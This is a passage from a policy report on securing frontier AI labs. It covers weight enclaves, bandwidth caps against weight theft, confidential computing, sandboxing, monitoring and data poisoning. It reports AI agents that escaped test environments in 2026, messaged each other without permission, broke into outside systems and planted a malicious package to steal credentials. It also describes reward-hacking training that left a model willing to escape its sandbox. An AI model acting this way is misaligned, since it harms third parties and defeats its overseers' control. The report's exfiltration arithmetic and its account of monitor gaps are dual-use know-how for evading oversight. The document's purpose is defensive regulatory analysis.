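Dual authorisation deals with the single corrupt employee or the single hijacked account. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights. A company can enforce such a rule through software that waits for a second approval, or through cryptography, by splitting the key so that neither person can use it alone. In the simplest version, the company draws a random string of bits $R$ as long as the key $K$. One person receives $R$ and the other receives $K \oplus R$, where $\oplus$ compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Each share on its own is random noise, but together they restore the key:

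$$R \oplus (K \oplus R) = K.$$

The cryptographic version is stronger because an administrator can't switch it off. Neither version helps if both people are corrupt, and NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. NIST also warns about emergencies in which waiting for a second person would be dangerous. Careless approval is probably the more common failure. Someone who receives fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so a rule should keep the number of requests small.

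### Moving and loading weights

Weights are exposed whenever a company sends them from where it trained the model to where customers use it. Encryption in transit stops eavesdroppers, but it doesn't help if the attacker owns the receiving machine or has altered its software. The sender therefore needs proof of the machine's identity and the software it runs before giving it the decryption key.

Attestation proves that an AI chip is running approved software. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of its basic software, signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends them to the party that holds the weights. That party releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match a list of approved versions. Thiergart and colleagues also want chips that work together to check one another in this way before exchanging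 data, without trusting the host computers between them.

A valid attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. A genuine version with an undiscovered flaw passes, and so does a version that a careless engineer has approved. An attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can produce the same proof on their own machine. Somebody also has to update the list of approved fingerprints with every software release, and an error in the list can stop a legitimate machine from starting.

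Once the weights are loaded, any program on the machine might copy them. Allowing only signed software blocks the easiest route, in which an intruder installs their own tool. Anthropic uses a version of this control, called "binary allowlisting", on its employees' devices, which can run only programs on an approved list. Thiergart and colleagues apply signing to everything that executes on the chips inside an enclave, down to the small routines that perform a single mathematical operation. They prohibit interactive coding there, so researchers can't type a command and run it immediately, because all code must first be tested and signed.

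This is a burden for a company whose researchers normally try many small changes in an afternoon. It also leaves a gap that no commercial product has closed: a compromised host computer might leak data by running approved routines, each harmless by itself, in an unapproved order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip's software could check that the routines run in an approved sequence, or the company could combine many small routines into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak data. Whether either remedy is feasible for real workloads is, they say, an open question.

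### Weight enclaves

A weight enclave combines these controls behind one boundary. In the SL5 draft, the company's protected network has no connection to the outside world, and the enclaves are isolated from the rest of that network. Only work that needs the weights takes place inside an enclave. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, on their own confined machines.

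The enclave protects the weights against an intruder who has already broken into the company's network and is moving from machine to machine towards them. Few paths lead into the enclave, and it runs little software, so there are few flaws to exploit.

The controls mainly burden research and large training runs. Thiergart and colleagues require each enclave to be in a single physical facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves, so a company that wants to train one model across several sites would have to carry encrypted storage devices between them. In their draft, they give a speculative example of training in which the sites synchronise once a day this way, but they acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible. They also don't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

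RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter version for models that have finished training. Its facilities would use data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that the critical components behave as designed. RAND says companies could build such a facility today with proven technology. It was less optimistic in 2024, when it concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new claim covers a much narrower case in which the software is fixed, connections are few and hardly anyone may enter. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for ordinary customers.

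Every enclave still needs an output channel, because a model that can't return answers is useless. The most distinctive control on weights applies to that channel.

### The outbound bandwidth limit

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in 2024, sets out the reasoning. Most secrets are small enough to steal in a moment, but model weights are enormous compared with the text a model produces. If the only cable out of the building is fast enough to carry the model's answers but far too slow for its weights, an intruder who controls every server inside still can't get the model out quickly. Engineers can also build and check a limit on a cable more easily than they can secure thousands of servers.

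The following numbers are illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or $10^{12}$ bytes. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If copying is to take a year, the cap must be about

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 32{,}000\ \text{bytes per second},$$

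or 32 kB/s. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so the cap allows about 8,000 tokens per second. A service that sends out one million tokens per second needs 4 MB/s, and an intruder with full use of that line could move the terabyte in just under three days.

Three other quantities change the result. A thief may be able to shrink the weights by a factor $r$ before sending them. The company may have $n$ exits, each with its own copy of the model behind it. And the weights may need protection for a time $T$ other than a year. For a model of size $M$, the cap on each exit is then

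$$B = \frac{M}{r \times n \times T}.$$

The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte model. The company can also compress its own text so that more answers fit under the same cap.

| Assumptions | Cap on each exit | Tokens per second, all exits together |
|---|---|---|
| One exit, one year, no compression | 32 kB/s | 8,000 |
| Thief shrinks the weights eightfold | 4 kB/s | 1,000 |
| Thief shrinks the weights eightfold, company shrinks its text tenfold | 4 kB/s | 10,000 |
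| Ten exits, one year, no compression | 3.2 kB/s | 8,000 |
| One exit, four months, no compression | 95 kB/s | 24,000 |
| Eightfold and tenfold compression, ten exits, four months | 1.2 kB/s | 30,000 |

The eightfold figure comes from an experiment by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes how they reduced a small model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss of ability, assuming that a thief would accept some further training afterwards to repair it. Their model began at two bytes per parameter. The illustrative model is already stored at one, so it needs to shrink only by a factor of eight to reach the same size per parameter. Brown and colleagues tested performance only on small models, but they infer from the way weights compress that larger models might shrink much further, which would lower the cap again.

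If a model's weights can leave through several exits, the cap has to apply to their combined traffic. If ten data centres each hold the model behind a cap of 32 kB/s, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the whole model in about five weeks. A rule that caps the rate per cable but not the number of cables therefore doesn't limit the total rate.

The four-month case is based on the estimated time until anyone can download an equally capable model. A shorter useful life makes the control easier to apply, because copying the weights only has to take longer than the model stays valuable. A company can also make slow copying harder by rearranging the weights periodically. Redwood Research points out that the order of a model's internal units can change without affecting its answers, so pieces stolen in March may not fit pieces stolen in April unless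 the thief can work out the new order.

### Compressing the answers

Redwood Research proposed that the company compress its answers before they reach the capped cable, with the help of a weaker model that it can afford to lose. A copy of the weak model runs on each side of the boundary and predicts the next token of the answer. Where the prediction is good, very little information has to cross. If the weak model gives the correct token a probability $q$, then an ideal code needs

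$$-\log_2 q$$

bits to send it. A token with a probability of 90 per cent costs about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in 16 costs 4 bits, against 32 bits for four bytes of plain text.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. A general-purpose model reduced real conversations between users and chatbots to 18 per cent of their original size. Small add-ons trained on particular topics brought this down to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when the system had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone. The tenfold figure in the table is based on this result. Letting the strong model rewrite its answers more concisely reduced maths and coding answers to about 3 per cent without harming their accuracy. Redwood Research had speculated that a hundredfold reduction was plausible, far more than the paper achieved for exact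 text.

The most extreme method has a small model attempt a problem and then ask the large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to cross the boundary. The small model closed between 23 and 72 per cent of the gap in ability on easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, it did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from the extra thinking. Ten bits is remarkably little data for the problems where the method works, but no company could serve customers this way yet.

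Compression helps both the defender and the thief, and in the example the benefits nearly cancel out. If the service with one million tokens per second compressed its text tenfold and set the cap at exactly the compressed rate, leaking a terabyte would take 29 days. A thief who compressed the weights eightfold would cut that to less than four days.

### What a cap can achieve in practice

Estimates of real traffic suggest that a cap alone would only briefly delay the theft of weights from a large public service. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about one terabyte in size, so a cap would delay a thief by roughly a day. A reader of the post used public traffic figures to guess that a data centre's daily output and a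 model's size are both between one and ten terabytes. Both estimates are rough, but they agree that a model is about the size of one day's output.

Redwood Research had been more hopeful about limits on outgoing data. In a 2024 post, it argued that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, since a company that expected much more use would have spent more on training. But a company sending out a terabyte per day would send several hundred times the size of the model in a year. Even then, Redwood gave only a 25 per cent chance that limits could cheaply stop any theft that did not involve entering the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence.

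The second, weaker claim looks right, because a cap works together with monitoring. Monitoring systems look for unusual traffic, strange requests and data hidden inside ordinary answers. They catch intruders who are greedy or careless, at the price of false alarms and of staff who can respond at any hour. On their own, they fail if the theft is over before anyone reacts. Brown and colleagues model the contest with a fixed daily probability $p$ of detection, so that the chance of remaining undetected for $T$ days is

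$$(1 - p)^T.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, an illustrative figure, a thief who needs three days has a 97 per cent chance of escaping notice. The chance falls to 63 per cent for a thief who needs 46 days, as with eightfold compression and a cap of 32 kB/s, and to less than 3 per cent for one who needs a full year. Real thefts would take longer than the cap alone implies, because an intruder can't use the line's full capacity without cutting off the customers, which somebody would notice.

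Anthropic has implemented a version of this combination. In 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", without giving a rate, and systems that block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. It expected eventually to reach limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before being detected, which implies that the first limits were not that low. Imposing a limit also had the unplanned benefit of forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

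The SL5 draft requires a hardware-enforced cap, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it, but gives no figure. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker, and list the thresholds among their open questions. Their control also assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for alternative controls where this isn't true. The assumption suits the case they have in mind, a company that uses a model internally to automate AI research, because the company can keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only conclusions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users sends out too much text for the assumption to hold, and couldn't run on a network without outside connections anyway.

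A single cap would soon be wrong for other reasons. In the table, the cap on one exit ranges from about 1 to 95 kB/s for the same model, and better compression could change it again next year. A drafter could instead set the minimum time that copying the weights must take and require the company to show its calculation, including the compression it assumes and every exit it counted.

Even a well-chosen cap limits only data sent over the network, so it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a storage device. Redwood Research also notes that intruders who can't remove the model might run it on the company's machines for their own requests, without the usual safeguards. This is less harmful than stealing a copy, because the company can end it once it finds out.

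### Confidential computing and its limits

While an ordinary server is running a model, the weights are unencrypted in its memory and on the connections between its chips. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can read them, and so can the staff of a cloud company that rents the server out.

Confidential computing shrinks this exposed area. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never has. Recent AI chips from Nvidia extend this protection to the chip and its links with other chips. The machine's operator can then run the model without being able to read it, and the owner of the weights can use attestation to check that the protection is on before sending them.

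Confidential computing no longer slows AI models much if engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without it on a server with eight B200 chips. Answering requests became 1 to 3 per cent slower, and training 10 to 13 per cent slower. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting communication between the chips and between the processor and each chip, rather than from the calculation itself. Every instruction to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer, so in a synthetic test that sent 181 instructions for each step, a step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. Standard software that hasn't been adapted can lose 30 to 40 per cent of its speed.

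Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but they describe their method in detail and also report the bad results. They didn't test training or use across several servers, which large models need, and they assumed the system was secure.

The security of confidential computing depends on the chip generation and the attacker. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips don't encrypt their own memory or the direct links between chips, and the next generation adds protection for both. A rule that requires only "confidential computing" would treat the two generations alike.

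Even the newer chips rely on the ordinary processor beside them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains that the protected region on the processor has full power to configure the AI chip, so a break-in there undermines the whole system. Nvidia's stated defenses do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections. They also do not cover denial of service, because whoever controls the host can always stop the machine. Confidential computing therefore protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

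Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the processor side. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two that other researchers published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both used a device attached to the server's main memory to extract secrets from protected regions. They exploited the fact that current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time, so someone who can observe or manipulate the encrypted memory can learn from the repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor, which a company can't do with a software update.

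Both attacks require physical access to the machine, so they are harder to carry out in a well-guarded data centre. Confidential computing is therefore a good control against remote intruders and a cloud company's curious administrators. Against a state that can place someone in the server room, it still depends on guards and locks, so a specification that accepts it for SL4 or SL5 has to require physical protection as well.

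Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to control the host computer's access to their memory. A chip would block that access before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring it. It would also resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. With a research design called Ascend-CC, the owner already doesn't have to trust the processor, but commercial chips don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time for the first SL5 facilities, which they hope companies can operate by 2028 or 2029.

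### Why weight controls do not stop distillation

All of these controls allow the model to answer its customers, and those answers are all a distiller needs. A bandwidth cap limits the total volume of answers but does not distinguish honest customers from those training an imitation. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 64 gigabytes of text. Sending them under a cap of 32 kB/s would take a little over three weeks, while sending the weights of the illustrative model would take a year.

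The American think tank IFP recommends that Congress and the agencies responsible for trade, competition and law enforcement help industry counter distillation. It separately recommends that defence and intelligence bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test those guidelines in a government facility.

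## Controls on development environments and research knowledge

Model weights are a few very large files that hardly anyone needs to open, whereas researchers change the development environment's code every day, install software from outside the company and constantly start new experiments. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, also write and run code there. In InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an OpenAI security engineer describes thousands of researchers building, altering and testing the environments in which models train.

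A rule that only signed programs may run is practical inside a weight enclave, where little changes, but would stop most research if it applied to every experiment outside the enclave. Openness also lets researchers read their colleagues' code and results, so they can reuse ideas and notice mistakes. A specification therefore has to govern how code, data and people get into the development environment and what can get out, because it can't list what the environment should contain.

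Even a company that reviews changes carefully can fall behind on checking them. Anthropic trains its models partly in practice environments, which are automatically scored tasks. In spring 2026 it was creating them faster than its systems could check them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

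### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on difficult hacking tasks. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared internal service for installing software that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents reached the internet through this service, exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test.

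Isolation failed because it depended on a service that itself had a route out of the isolated environment. OpenAI already had systems that scan its models' intermediate reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. The company was also slow to respond to early signs. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it used knowledge of what the agents had done to improve that monitoring.

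OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The tests took place in an environment belonging to a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did, so they didn't need to defeat any isolation. Nobody checked the connections before the tests began or monitored the runs as they happened.

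The consequences continued into the autumn, when the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

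### Eight controls in a form that an inspector can check

The wordings and figures in this table are illustrative rather than taken from a standard.

| Control | Requirement | Inspector's test |
|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | Machines in one zone reach another only through connections on an approved list | Try other routes from a machine in each zone |
| Managed workstations | Only devices the company manages can open research code and documents | Try to sign in from an unmanaged laptop |
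| Reviewed and signed code | Shared systems run only code that a second person has approved and the build system has signed | Submit an unsigned program, then trace ten running programs back to their approvals |
| Package controls | Outside software comes only from an internal store, in recorded versions | Request an unlisted package and compare installed files with the record |
| Short-lived credentials | Access to sensitive systems expires after one hour | Try an expired credential and ask for a list of those that never expire |
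| Isolated test environments | The environment blocks all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and staff verify this before every run | Attempt connections from inside and match each run to its check |
| Protected logs | A copy of every entry reaches a separately administered system within a minute | Ask an administrator of the monitored system to delete an entry |
| Data screening | Outside data waits in a holding area until it passes screening and a named person releases it | Submit a harmless marked file and see where it goes |

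These tests check that a control is present and working on the day of the visit. Most are cheap enough for a company to automate and repeat daily, which matters because development environments change often.

### Networks, workstations and code

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine they compromise. To protect research knowledge against organised criminals and insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend restricting traffic between internal machines as well as traffic entering and leaving the company. The usual weak point is where zones share a service. In July, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of research machines, so the problem extended inside the outer boundary.

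The new design in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* assumes that an intruder may take over any single machine or service. Firewalls outside each machine enforce its limits, so a compromised machine can't change them. A drafter would therefore need to require that the list of approved connections include the shared services for logging, signing in and installing software. Otherwise, a company could list only the links between its research zones, pass an inspection and still repeat the July failure.

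Workstations need their own rules because people read and write research knowledge on laptops, so it can't stay on guarded servers. On a managed workstation, the company controls the software, updates and encryption. At the security level meant to stop insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban personal devices from AI research, block external storage and restrict copying and screen captures. These measures stop malicious software and casual copying, but they don't stop someone from photographing the screen or remembering what was on it.

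In code review, a second person approves each change a programmer proposes. The build system then turns the approved code into a program, which is signed so that machines can refuse to run unsigned programs. An attacker could still corrupt the build system so that it signs a program that differs from the code the reviewer read. Reproducible builds guard against this. Two separate systems build the program from the same code, and the company checks that the results have identical fingerprints.

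Agents complicate the rule that a second person must approve changes. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, both may overlook the same flaw or share a hidden fault. Anthropic has automated the review of changes to its infrastructure code, which helps it handle the volume of changes. For code that controls access, isolation or logging, a rule should still require a human approver who didn't direct the agent that wrote it.

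Review also has to cover what the company releases. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026 that involved no attacker. A misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, and five days later a routine update of the company's coding tool accidentally included source code. A valid signature on such an update proves only that it came from the company, so a separate check has to compare its contents with a list of what is approved for release.

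### Packages and credentials

AI developers build on large amounts of free software that strangers maintain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through such software as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, but rated hardware tampering as much harder for the two weakest classes. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry from which programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, from which the model obtained credentials for other systems.

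The basic defence is pinning, where the company records the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses and its machines block anything that doesn't match. An internal package store can also impose a waiting period before accepting new packages. The registry's own security systems removed the malicious package, so even a one-day wait would have kept it out. Pinned packages also miss security updates, so a rule should set a maximum time for installing urgent fixes as well as a minimum wait for everything else.

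The internal store needs strong protection, as the July incident showed. It has to connect to the internet to collect software and to the research machines to deliver it, which makes it a bridge between the two. It is safer to use one system to collect and inspect packages and another, with no outside connection, to deliver them.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a stolen password or digital key. A credential stolen at a random moment in its lifetime remains useful for half that lifetime on average, which is six months for a key that lasts a year and half an hour for one that lasts an hour. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from keys that people forget in old files. OpenAI's agents used some keys that other people had left exposed online.

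Programs can renew credentials automatically, so researchers are mostly slowed down when they need approval for unusual access. The control fails if an intruder takes over the system that issues the credentials, so that system needs the strictest protection. Many companies also have a few old accounts that never expire because some forgotten program depends on them. Anthropic says it has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but doesn't say by how much.

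### Isolated test environments

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running code that a company doesn't trust. The safest default is to block all outbound traffic and allow only the few connections the work requires. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, because it blocks only the destinations that somebody thought to include.

After the incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Before each evaluation, staff verify the configuration and have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

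Some of the practices concern the test rather than the sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's figures support this. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Anthropic also wants evaluators to state in the prompt what a model should not do, since a model falsely told that it has no internet access may treat real systems as simulated. A prompt is easy to change, but a model can ignore it, so it can't replace a technical barrier.

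OpenAI at first kept some connections and strengthened the barriers around them. Its technical report describes two independent layers of network isolation and sandboxes built on virtual machines. These are simulated computers that keep the code they run separate from the real computer. However, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October.

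During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the barriers, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had kept limited connections for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and the models instead work with simulated websites and a large stored collection of web pages.

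OpenAI has cut off the models in training from the internet but not the researchers, who can presumably still work from their offices. This should disrupt their work less than disconnecting entire data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom InfoCom cites, had warned that full disconnection would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, and doubted that this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. A regulator could require the narrower measure now and reserve full disconnection for the highest security level.

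Some tests need the live internet, so the default can't cover them. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For such tests, the rule must require continuous monitoring and a way to stop the run.

### Logs and alerts

An intruder with administrator rights can usually delete the traces on a machine, and so can a dishonest employee or an agent that has gained such rights. A log is reliable only if it is beyond their reach. One method is to chain the entries together. If $e_i$ is the latest entry, $h_{i-1}$ the previous fingerprint and $H$ the function that computes fingerprints, then the new fingerprint is

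$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a system with different administrators.

A log that nobody reads prevents nothing. Anthropic had full transcripts of its incidents, which is how it could reconstruct them, but the earliest dated from April. Office of Rep. Casar, in a letter to the company, criticised the delay of roughly three months and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including even one of the six that mattered:

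$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.04.$$

Automated monitors can read everything, and Anthropic has added one that blocks an action before it happens if the model seems to be trying to escape, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI relies more on staff, who must respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been soon enough for the July intrusion, which developed over days, but a fast agent could do serious damage in less than half an hour. OpenAI is also working on tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

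Monitoring partly makes up for imperfect isolation. OpenAI's attacking agents found ways out, but by the company's own assessment they found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. An inspector could test this claim by triggering a harmless alarm without notice and timing the response.

### Outside data and hidden changes to a model

Training data can carry an attack into a company, much as a software package can. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening and human review. The screening checks for text that could plant hidden behaviour in a model trained on it or manipulate a model that processes it. A stored web collection like OpenAI's is easier to screen because the copy is fixed, whereas a live page may change after the check.

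Inspecting the holding area is easier than judging the quality of the screening. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection remains an open research problem. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant backdoors in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the same number is enough for larger models, an attacker doesn't need to control a noticeable share of the training data.

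Checking a sample of the data would rarely find so few documents. With 250 among $N$, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{N}\right)^n.$$

In a collection of one billion documents, reviewers would have to read about 2.8 million to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one, and they would still have to recognise it. Automated filters can scan the whole collection, but an attacker who learns how they work can write text that passes, so the filters' rules are worth protecting too.

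Poisoned data is one way to attack a model's integrity. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion can give a model a political slant, which is fairly easy to detect, or a backdoor that responds to a particular cue. It could also make a model pursue the attacker's interests without any cue, but this remains hypothetical, since Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the necessary abilities. Backdoors are already feasible. In 2025, a security researcher placed text in public code collections, and that text later let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

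Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft, sabotage and manipulation of models as threats to prevent. But there is no equivalent of RAND's security levels for model integrity. Banerjee and Aarne instead outline four lines of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped.

| Defence | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Restricts who can change data, code and weights, and records every change in logs that nobody can alter | Poisoned text can arrive from public sources without any break-in |
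| Data auditing | Filters the data and records where each part came from | Filters miss carefully written text |
| Model auditing | Tests the model's behaviour and examines its weights for hidden patterns | A test may never include the right cue |
| AI control | Monitors the model in use and blocks harmful actions | Acts only after the company has deployed a compromised model |

Anthropic's experience suggests caution about model auditing. The company acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the July incidents, although no attacker was trying to hide it. A deliberate backdoor should be harder to find. In an experiment, the company also trained a model on 80 practice environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had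 before the training. Careless inputs, as well as hostile ones, can therefore damage a model's integrity, and the same records help with both.

Those records are the easiest part for a regulator to specify. For every model it releases, a company could keep a signed history that links the final weights to each earlier checkpoint, the code that produced it, the fingerprint of the data and the people who approved each step. An inspector could pick a checkpoint at random and ask the company to prove where it came from. A complete history would reveal an unauthorised change to the weights. It wouldn't prove that the data was clean, but if someone later discovered poisoned documents, the company could work out which models had been trained on them.

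### RAND's levels for research knowledge

People carry research knowledge in their heads, so even a perfectly secure computer system doesn't keep it secret. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorts 44 attack vectors into the same nine categories as RAND's earlier work on model weights. Most of the vectors are also the same, and the six new ones are looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out in conversation, former employees, surveillance from inside the workplace, surveillance from outside it, and poisoned data that makes a model leak what it has learned.

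The study defines five insight security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and assumes that the company already has suitable protection for its weights.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, private copies of AI models for internal testing | Minimal |
| 2 | Access according to role, sharing within the teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
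| 3 | Formal compartments with access lists, no personal devices, pinned packages | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, work on networks without outside connections, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Heavy |
| 5 | No one in more than one top compartment, work only at approved sites | Severe enough to reshape the company |

These controls are organised around compartmentalisation. A compartment contains the people, documents and systems that deal with one body of knowledge, and outsiders have no access to it. At level 2, compartmentalisation is an informal habit. At level 3, the company names its compartments, lists their members and enforces the lists through its access system. At level 4, the operating system keeps compartments apart, so even an administrator of one can't open files in another.

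To check a compartment, an inspector can choose a specific technique, ask who is allowed to know it, and compare that list with the accounts that can open the relevant code and documents. The check should also cover AI tools, since an assistant should have no wider access than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal restricted material to someone who couldn't have opened it directly.

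The evidence behind the levels is limited. Twenty experts, half of them attending remotely, took part in a workshop in May 2025, nearly a year before the first of the test-environment incidents. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals into a five-point scale. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures, which most specialists from intelligence agencies considered essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity considered excessive.

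### What compartments cost

The experts in RAND's study mostly accepted both that strong measures are needed to stop states and that they are expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection justifies the cost in a particular company. Nobody in the study measured how much compartments slow research, but a simple example shows why the loss could be large. Suppose a company has 20 important techniques and everyone knows all of them. One recruited employee can betray all 20, and any researcher can try combining any two, which gives

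$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

possible pairs. If the company divides the techniques into five compartments of four, with no shared members, a single recruit can betray only four. But each compartment contains just six pairs, so its researchers can explore 30 of the 190 combinations between them. The possible loss to a spy falls by 80 per cent, and the combinations open to research fall by 84 per cent.

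In real research, most pairs of techniques are probably useless together, so a company can put related ones in the same compartment. It can also let a few senior people see several compartments, though those people become the obvious targets. The benefit of compartments is also uncertain, because a competitor may discover the technique independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and that the most valuable ones are not necessarily easier to protect.

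This favours reserving the stricter controls for a short list of techniques. A regulator could reasonably require levels 1 and 2 across the whole environment, since they cost little and resemble ordinary good practice. Level 3 compartments make sense for techniques likely to stay both secret and valuable for a year or more. Applying levels 4 and 5 to everything a laboratory knows would place their full burden on routine work, including much that competitors already know.

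Compartments also create a safety risk. In the OpenAI incident, one team saw troubling behaviour weeks before the break-in, but the people who later had to respond didn't understand its significance. OpenAI doesn't blame compartments for this, but stricter compartments would make such failures more likely. A specification that requires compartments should therefore exempt reports of security problems and dangerous model behaviour, and name a team that can receive these reports from every part of the company.

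## Controls on facilities, hardware and staff

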